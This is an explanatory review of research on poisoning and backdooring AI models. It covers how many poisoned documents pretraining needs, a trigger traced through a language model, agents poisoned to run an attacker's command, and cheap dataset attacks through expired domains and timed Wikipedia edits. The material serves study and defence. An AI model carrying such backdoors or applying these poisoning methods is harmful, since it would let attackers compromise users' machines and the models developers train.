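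Studies differ on whether inputs that resemble the trigger also activate the backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' tests, other glasses and patterns never did. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also report that fine-tuned language models usually behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The training data may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, paired each triggered conversation with a matching one that lacked the trigger and ended in a refusal, which teaches a model to react to the trigger alone.

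### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on held-out examples like those it will process in use. These tests measure accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker has left intact. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the bottom right corner was dark in every ordinary image, so none of these images would have activated the backdoor, however many were tested.

If a trigger appears by chance in one of every million inputs, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the trigger would add only one wrong answer to the roughly 1,200 that a model with 88% accuracy already gives on that test.

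Trying out possible triggers is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The search is easier if similar words also activate the backdoor, but the tester still has to recognise the bad behaviour, and an answer that leaks data or praises a product may look normal.

Making a model robust to small changes in its input doesn't solve this either. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

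### Following a trigger through a language model

Researchers who study what a trigger does inside a network need a model with a known backdoor that is safe to publish. Godey, Antoun and colleagues built such models in *Gaperon* (2025), planting two triggers of three Latin words each while pretraining a family of English-French language models. One trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch from English to German. For each trigger, the training data included 25,600 poisoned samples, which were English texts that continued in French or German after the trigger. The model saw each sample once.

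*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, May 2026) traced the French trigger through the version with eight billion parameters. This model has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each layer updates the lists using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position, so information about all nine tokens of the Latin words has to reach that position.

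Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which compares three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on an English text that ends with the trigger, and store its internal numbers.
2. Run it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored numbers in one part of the network.

If the output moves back towards French, the restored part carries some of the trigger's effect. They measured this with D, the average raw score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones:

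recovery = (D_patched − D_noisy) / (D_triggered − D_noisy)

D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a difference of 6.4. If restoring one part raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, that part would account for 4.0 of the 6.4, or about 63% of the effect.

The trigger's signal passes through the network in three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the Latin words into the last position, with no single head contributing more than about 3%. The signal stays at that position through most of the remaining layers, and no single component adds much to it. The feed-forward part of the last layer then turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

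During the middle stage, the signal doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a text was French or English. The classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer, but in most of the middle and later layers they classified the triggered text as English. The signal was still present in those layers, since replacing the numbers at the last position removed about 95% of the effect, even in a gentler test that used common English words instead of noise. Part of that result would hold for any behaviour, because the model always predicts from the last position. The researchers also suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, but the evidence for this is weaker because they found no stable French-English direction in those layers.

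The trigger's three words usually worked in any order. They worked 98.9% of the time in their original order, about 96% in four of the five other orders, and 70% when completely reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled the nine tokens, breaking up the words, the model preferred French in only 12% of cases. The model seems to recognise each word separately and then add up the results, largely regardless of order. A near-trigger test that only shuffled tokens would not have shown that the reordered words also activate the backdoor.

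In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the backdoor uses its own components. In three sizes of Gaperon, they ranked attention heads by their effect on the trigger and, separately, by their effect on the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. Poisoning may therefore only need to connect the trigger to an ability the model already has. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' digit classifier had developed first-layer filters that only detected the trigger.

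The evidence for shared machinery is uneven. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the model became much worse at predicting German text, but French was not significantly affected in the two larger models. They think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it became a default. Kulumba and colleagues got usable results only for French, but they see their work as confirming the shared machinery because the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

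Both teams also warn against generalising from a harmless language switch to other backdoors. There are some hints that harmful backdoors also use mechanisms the model already has. Zhang and colleagues found that their trigger suppressed the internal signal that normally leads a model to refuse. In the neuron-pruning study, the model's internal representations of harmful requests with a trigger came to resemble those of harmless requests. But these backdoors were introduced through fine-tuning, and nobody has yet traced in the same detail how a harmful backdoor introduced during pretraining works inside a network.

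## How much poisoned data does a language model need?

The Gaperon team planted each of its triggers with 25,600 poisoned samples, which was easy because the team controlled the training data. An outsider has to get documents onto the public web and from there into a developer's corpus, so it matters how few are enough. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. All but one of its attacks still worked after clean post-training. The exception was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, worked at 0.001%.

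If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are safer than small ones because developers train them on more text. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 0.1% of the corpus is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. Anthropic objects that experiments that poison a fixed percentage of the data therefore include amounts of poison that would probably never occur in practice.

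The percentage of poisoned data matters only if clean text dilutes the poison. Clean data diluted it in the filter that learned two averages, but did not affect the weight of a trigger word that never occurred in clean mail. Language models could resemble either case.

### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its corpus grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and corpus. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated each setup from three different random starts, for a total of 72 models.

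The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

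The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of each corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
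| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

There are two possible explanations. Clean text may not dilute this kind of poison, or it may dilute it a little while larger models make up the difference by learning more from each example. The main comparison can't separate these explanations because model and corpus grew together. The extra runs on the two smaller models can, and the attack had similar success in them with four times as much clean data. However, those runs covered a fairly narrow range, from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter.

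Souly and colleagues did not test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum needed for this attack could be anywhere in that range.

### Teaching a model to switch languages

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so for further tests Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints. They started from the checkpoint halfway through training and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, the models had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had trained on much more clean text.

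The model needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up a larger share of a batch, the set of 1,024 texts used in one training step. Each step adjusts the parameters once for the whole batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. For example, five steps would take about 510 poisoned samples in batches that were 10% poisoned, and 2,560 in batches that were 50% poisoned. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a huge corpus would rarely have two in the same batch, and so would waste few of them.

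Souly and colleagues also compared versions of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They gave each version a short run of fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, even though the last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

Four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,000 samples, 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The number an attacker needs may stay nearly constant as clean data grows, but it depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, the learning rate and how the poisoned samples are spread through training.

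### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without a trigger. They mixed these with harmless instructions and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the amount of clean data. The models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger.

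They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach the language switch to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering its setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of samples needed from 20 to 90.

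To summarise such results, Souly and colleagues had a program search for simple formulas that fit them. For Llama it found

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the poison count. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset matters less and less. According to this formula, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. The formula for the Pythia pretraining tests doesn't include the size of the dataset at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so it would be risky to extend these to much larger datasets.

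*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports the same pattern in earlier attacks on fine-tuning, where a small number of poisoned samples, often under 1% of the data, tended to be enough for the attack to succeed.

### What clean training does afterwards

A backdoor can fade if training continues without poison. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean steps lowered the rate by about the same amount. Heavy poisoning had also made the model react to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A little clean training largely stopped this while the real trigger still worked, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

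Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into the training data in three ways. All three produced attack success rates near 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength right after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last. Because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

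In fine-tuning, where the poisoned samples came in the training order could determine whether the attack worked. When they all came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. When they came at the very end, the attack worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. It failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then, as it does in many training schedules. An attacker who posts documents on the web cannot control the order of the training data or the learning rate.

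These results have limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that do little harm, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, although a small amount of training aimed directly at the language switch removed most of it.

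### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful behaviour and added the post-training that the earlier study lacked. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing terminal commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

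Only the pretraining text contained poison. In post-training, the models learned first from more than 140,000 examples of good answers, then from about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands on 200 terminal tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, with a family of ordinary-looking file paths that a user's own request might contain. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests, with 32 tries per request. The table gives the results after all the post-training, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

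| Trigger | Model | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
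| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try count because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the two columns together show that repetition helps less than it would if the tries were independent. If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed at least once on 44% of requests, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated on a small group of requests. The agent obeyed the trigger in about one try in six on those requests, and never in 32 tries on the other 90%.

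The controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

It is harder to say how much of the backdoor post-training removed. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string, the 32-try figure was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first post-training stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% at the end. The test can't reveal everything a freshly pretrained model has learned from the poison because, as Hu and colleagues explain, the model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The rise from 30.2% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that post-training strengthened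 the backdoor. But once the behaviour had appeared, preference training and reinforcement learning removed almost none of it.

The way the documents were written also made a large difference, which neither their number nor the poison rate reflects. The figures in the table are for documents that state the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With documents that imitate an agent's conversations instead, the 92.7% fell to 3.2% at the same poison rate.

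### With less poison

The main comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus, because all three models trained on the same corpus. For each model, 0.1% was the same amount of poison, roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, but ran each test only once. The first three rows below use the full corpus of 100 billion tokens. The other rows use a corpus suited to each model's size, with 15 billion tokens for the smallest model, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest.

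| Model and trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, rare | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion, rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion, rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion, rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion, rare | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
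| 0.6 billion, rare | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 4 billion, ordinary | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Four other runs with 250 documents, one for each trigger on the two smaller models, also had no successes.

With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time in the smallest, middle-sized and largest models. These results would be similar if success depended only on the number of poisoned documents. The poison rate doesn't explain them either, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model had the highest rate of the three and the lowest success. The runs also don't fit the pattern of larger models being more vulnerable, which Hu and colleagues say holds across all their configurations. Much of this variation could be chance, since three runs of the same 1.7-billion-parameter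 model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% even at a poison rate of 0.1%.

Hu's documents were much shorter than Souly's, at about 200 tokens each. Souly's 250 documents are therefore closest in total length to Hu's runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In those runs, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, given 32 tries, and on almost none in the smaller ones. So an amount of text that reliably made a model produce gibberish was far too little to make an agent reliably issue a harmful command after post-training. It isn't clear whether the smaller models never learned the behaviour or lost it later.

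### A belief that fades

Attackers can also use poisoned data to try to change a model's opinions, which doesn't require a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models on short texts that favoured one company over a rival. They used three pairs of rivals and five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and pretrained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

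The researchers compared the probability a model gave to a statement favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same statement after the names were swapped. The score is the share of test statements for which the attacker's version was more probable. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to the score.

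| Model | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected all the models about equally in pretraining, but less of the effect remained in the larger ones. In the largest model, the remaining shift hardly depended on the poison rate. It was 2.3 points at 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Differences of a point or two probably mean little, since Graf and colleagues used only 20 test statements for each pair of companies.

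Their figures from before fine-tuning also help show whether the amount of poison or its rate matters more, though they don't use them that way. Because the corpus grew with the model, the 709-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.001% was trained on about 284,000 tokens of poison, close to the 260,000 for the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01%. The models' biases shifted by similar amounts, 11.1 and 9.5 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points. This suggests that the amount of poison can matter more than its rate even without a trigger, though other pairs match less closely, and the larger model's greater ability to learn may again have offset some of the dilution.

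### Why do the two studies point in opposite directions?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models had stronger backdoors after post-training, but in Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the bias. The experiments differ in at least four ways, and no one has varied these differences one at a time.

The poisoning may have lasted in one experiment and faded in the other mainly because the clean data contradicted only one of the planted beliefs. Ordinary web text contains plenty of opinions about well-known companies, including favourable ones about the rival, but nothing about an invented connection between a string and a command. The difference between a behaviour and a belief may explain less. Hu and colleagues think their prose documents worked so well because the model learned the connection as a fact, which later training never corrected, and on that account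 both teams planted beliefs.

The trigger could matter for a similar reason. Fine-tuning on text without the trigger is unlikely to change how the model responds to the trigger. However, any training that changes how the model answers questions may also change a general preference for one company. This explanation fits both sets of results, but testing it directly would require planting the same belief with and without a trigger.

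The two studies also barely overlap in model size. Graf's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, while Hu's strongest results came from models with 1.7 and 4 billion. The results don't conflict much where the sizes are closest. Hu's 0.6-billion model issued the command in 0.7% of single tries with the ordinary string, and the bias in Graf's 709-million model had almost disappeared. The effect of size might reverse somewhere above a billion parameters, or size might affect the two kinds of poison differently.

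Finally, Hu's 32-try count can give a rare behaviour a high score, whereas Graf's score records only which of two statements is more probable. This difference can't explain everything, though, because Hu's largest model obeyed the ordinary string in half of its single tries. Graf and colleagues could also measure the bias before and after fine-tuning and calculate the share that remained, but Hu and colleagues had no reliable measurement from before post-training. Their success rate might therefore grow with model size because larger models learn the behaviour better in pretraining, retain it better afterwards, or both.

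### When count matters and when rate matters

The evidence that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is strongest when a distinctive trigger activates a simple behaviour, the poison is spread through the data, and the test comes soon after the poisoned training. In that case, a larger corpus helps the attacker because it draws on more sources they might be able to write to, while the number of documents they need hardly changes. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, and their results support this for the gibberish attack up to 13 billion parameters.

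The poisoning rate matters more when the poison has to overcome the effect of clean data, as in the general decline in quality that Halder and colleagues measured and in Nightshade's attack on image generators trained from scratch. When an attack targets a single subject, the relevant rate may be the poison's share of the material on that subject rather than of the whole corpus.

Neither rule has good support yet for harmful behaviour that has to survive full post-training. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach, but that number comes from the gibberish test. Judging by Hu's results, an attacker who wants to control an agent would probably need far more. Settling the question would require several runs at each of several document counts, with the size of the corpus varied separately and the same post-training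 throughout. That much pretraining would take a lot of computing, since each run of the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 graphics processors.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter model, but they are extrapolating from three sizes to models they describe as orders of magnitude larger. They also planted only a fixed command. It is unknown whether poisoned data could train an agent to adapt its attack to each system, or to hide a different flaw in every program it writes. Many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is also unknown.

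## How does poisoned data get into training sets, and which attacks have been seen in use?

An outsider who wants to poison a model has to get data into a training set that someone else collects. The simplest way is to publish web pages, or comment on other people's, and wait for a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) to pick up the text. This costs almost nothing, but the attacker can't be sure that the crawler will reach the pages or that the developer's quality filters will keep them.

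Companies hire outside annotators to label pictures, write example answers and rate a model's answers, and a dishonest annotator can alter this data directly. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face recogniser with only 57 altered photographs, which one annotator could easily supply. A company can give the same item to several annotators and compare their labels, but this works less well for long written answers, which differ from person to person anyway.

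Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback. Spam filters learn from this feedback, and chatbot developers may train on their users' ratings and conversations. A single user usually has little influence, so an attacker needs many accounts or helpers.

### Lapsed domains behind dataset links

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for more reliable ways to get poisoned data into training sets. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a caption for each picture. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers don't distribute the pictures, so every user has to download them from the original websites.

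Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The dataset still links to the old address, so anyone who downloads it later gets whatever the new owner has put there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions but can read them before choosing which domains to buy.

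To estimate the cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. They then ranked these by pictures per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of about 41,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 408 million captioned images.

The table shows how much of each dataset an attacker could get for $1,000. The shares are minimum figures from the paper, and the last column multiplies them by the dataset's size.

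| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

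For the same money, an attacker can buy a smaller share of the larger datasets but far more images than in the smaller ones. If an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, as it did for simple backdoors in language models, the largest datasets are the cheapest to attack.

Even a new dataset can contain links to expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the image links, and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

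To test whether controlling some of the images is enough to change a model, Carlini and colleagues also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a version of CLIP on the result. The attack made the model give one particular image a chosen wrong label 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time. For these tests they picked images with suitable captions on domains that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The $60 figure is therefore the price of an arbitrary 0.01% of the dataset, and an attacker with a specific goal may have to pay more.

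Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed owners. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. They counted a download only if requests from one internet address covered at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

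Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the attack, by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed since the dataset's release, mostly for reasons such as resizing or a site closing down. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence against large, crude attacks on those two datasets, but the search could have missed an attacker who altered a few images only slightly.

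### Edits timed before a snapshot

An attacker can also poison training data through a page they control for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but language-model developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after a volunteer removes it from the article. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

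Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could often predict to within about half an hour when a Wikipedia snapshot would copy a given article. The attacker has to make the edit before then, but if he makes it too early, somebody may undo it before the article is copied. The researchers made no edits themselves. They compared their predictions with 18 months of Wikipedia's records and estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

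That estimate makes two assumptions that are unfavorable to the attacker. It counts an edit as too late if it might have missed the snapshot, and it assumes that volunteers had the longest possible time to undo it. About a third of the recorded corrections took more than an hour, so the true rate could be a good deal higher. However, Wikipedia can block accounts and limit how fast they edit, which would stop anyone from attacking a large part of the encyclopedia at once.

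Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions Carlini and colleagues studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict the timing more accurately. Developers of multilingual models also often depend more on Wikipedia than developers of English models do.

### What the maintainers changed

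Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about split-view poisoning and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file does. A program downloading the dataset can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

CC-3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION datasets now have published hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but the check protects only people who switch it on. Publishing hashes hasn't become standard practice, as three large datasets published after the paper first appeared came without them.

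One reason may be that the check also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had unchanged hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably been resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash, which stays the same under small changes, would keep more of them. But it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, since an attacker can compute a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

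For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in a random order, or holding back each snapshot while volunteers review recent edits. According to their records, volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. They notified Wikipedia but don't report that it changed its procedure. Neither remedy would help much with a general web crawl, which has no trusted original of each page to compare against and no volunteers reviewing changes.

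### Altered models offered for download

An attacker can also train a model himself and persuade others to use it, which avoids having to get poisoned data into someone else's training set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can change it with little outside oversight. If an attacker publishes the changed model, its users also get whatever he has planted in it.

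In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at the software-security company Semgrep, tested how cheaply a model can be poisoned. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to replace one set of coding conventions with another, even when the user had explicitly told it not to. She then planted a backdoor by training the model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report, adds that behaviours planted this way can stay hidden until specific conditions activate them.

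Ten examples were enough partly because Paxton-Fear controlled the training. She could choose the model, the examples, the learning rate and the number of repetitions, and nobody trained the model further before she tested it. Someone who posts text online controls none of this. The learning rate alone made a large difference in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, and 250 documents planted in pretraining had no effect on Hu and colleagues' finished agents. A dishonest supplier can therefore alter a model with very little data, but Paxton-Fear's result doesn't show that ten web pages could do the same to a commercial chatbot.

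The case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describe several ways for a dishonest supplier to find users. In 2023 researchers at Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it got one fact wrong, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. In the same year another researcher created accounts there in the names of real organisations. Employees took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, which gave him the power to replace any models they uploaded. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private software stores that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. The stores held over 1,000 different AI models, and about 70% of the stores also allowed outsiders to change the contents.

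Attacks on coding agents can do more harm because these agents run commands as well as write code. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or an altered model can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

### What attackers have done so far

MITRE gives each technique in ATLAS a maturity label. "Realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident, and "Demonstrated" means that researchers have made it work on a realistic system. Training-data poisoning is "Realized". Of the five ways to craft adversarial data, only manual modification is "Realized". The other four are white-box optimisation, query-based optimisation, transfer and the insertion of backdoor triggers, and all are "Demonstrated".

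MITRE also classifies its case studies as incidents or exercises, a useful but imperfect distinction. For example, it lists as an incident a 2020 case in which outside researchers found they could reach the private code and stored video of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. That access would have let an attacker poison the training data, but there is no sign that anyone did.

The clearest criminal cases involve face recognition. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California. He put photographs of himself in various wigs on forged driving licences with other people's details, then wore the same wig in the selfie required by the identity service ID.me. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison. This is at most a borderline adversarial example, because the face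 matcher correctly matched two pictures of the same man and the deception relied mostly on the forged licence.

In Shanghai, two people got past the face recognition of a government tax system by hijacking the camera feed. They issued false invoices through a shell company and collected $77 million. Like an adversarial example, their attack targeted the model's input, but they didn't have to keep their changes small because no human was looking at the pictures.

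The best-known poisoning incident was the 2016 attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to send Tay abusive messages, and it began to write similar messages to other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The attackers needed no technical skill because Tay learned from strangers almost immediately and without review. Developers of current chatbots usually collect conversations first and train on a selection later, so the same campaign would be slower and less certain to work.

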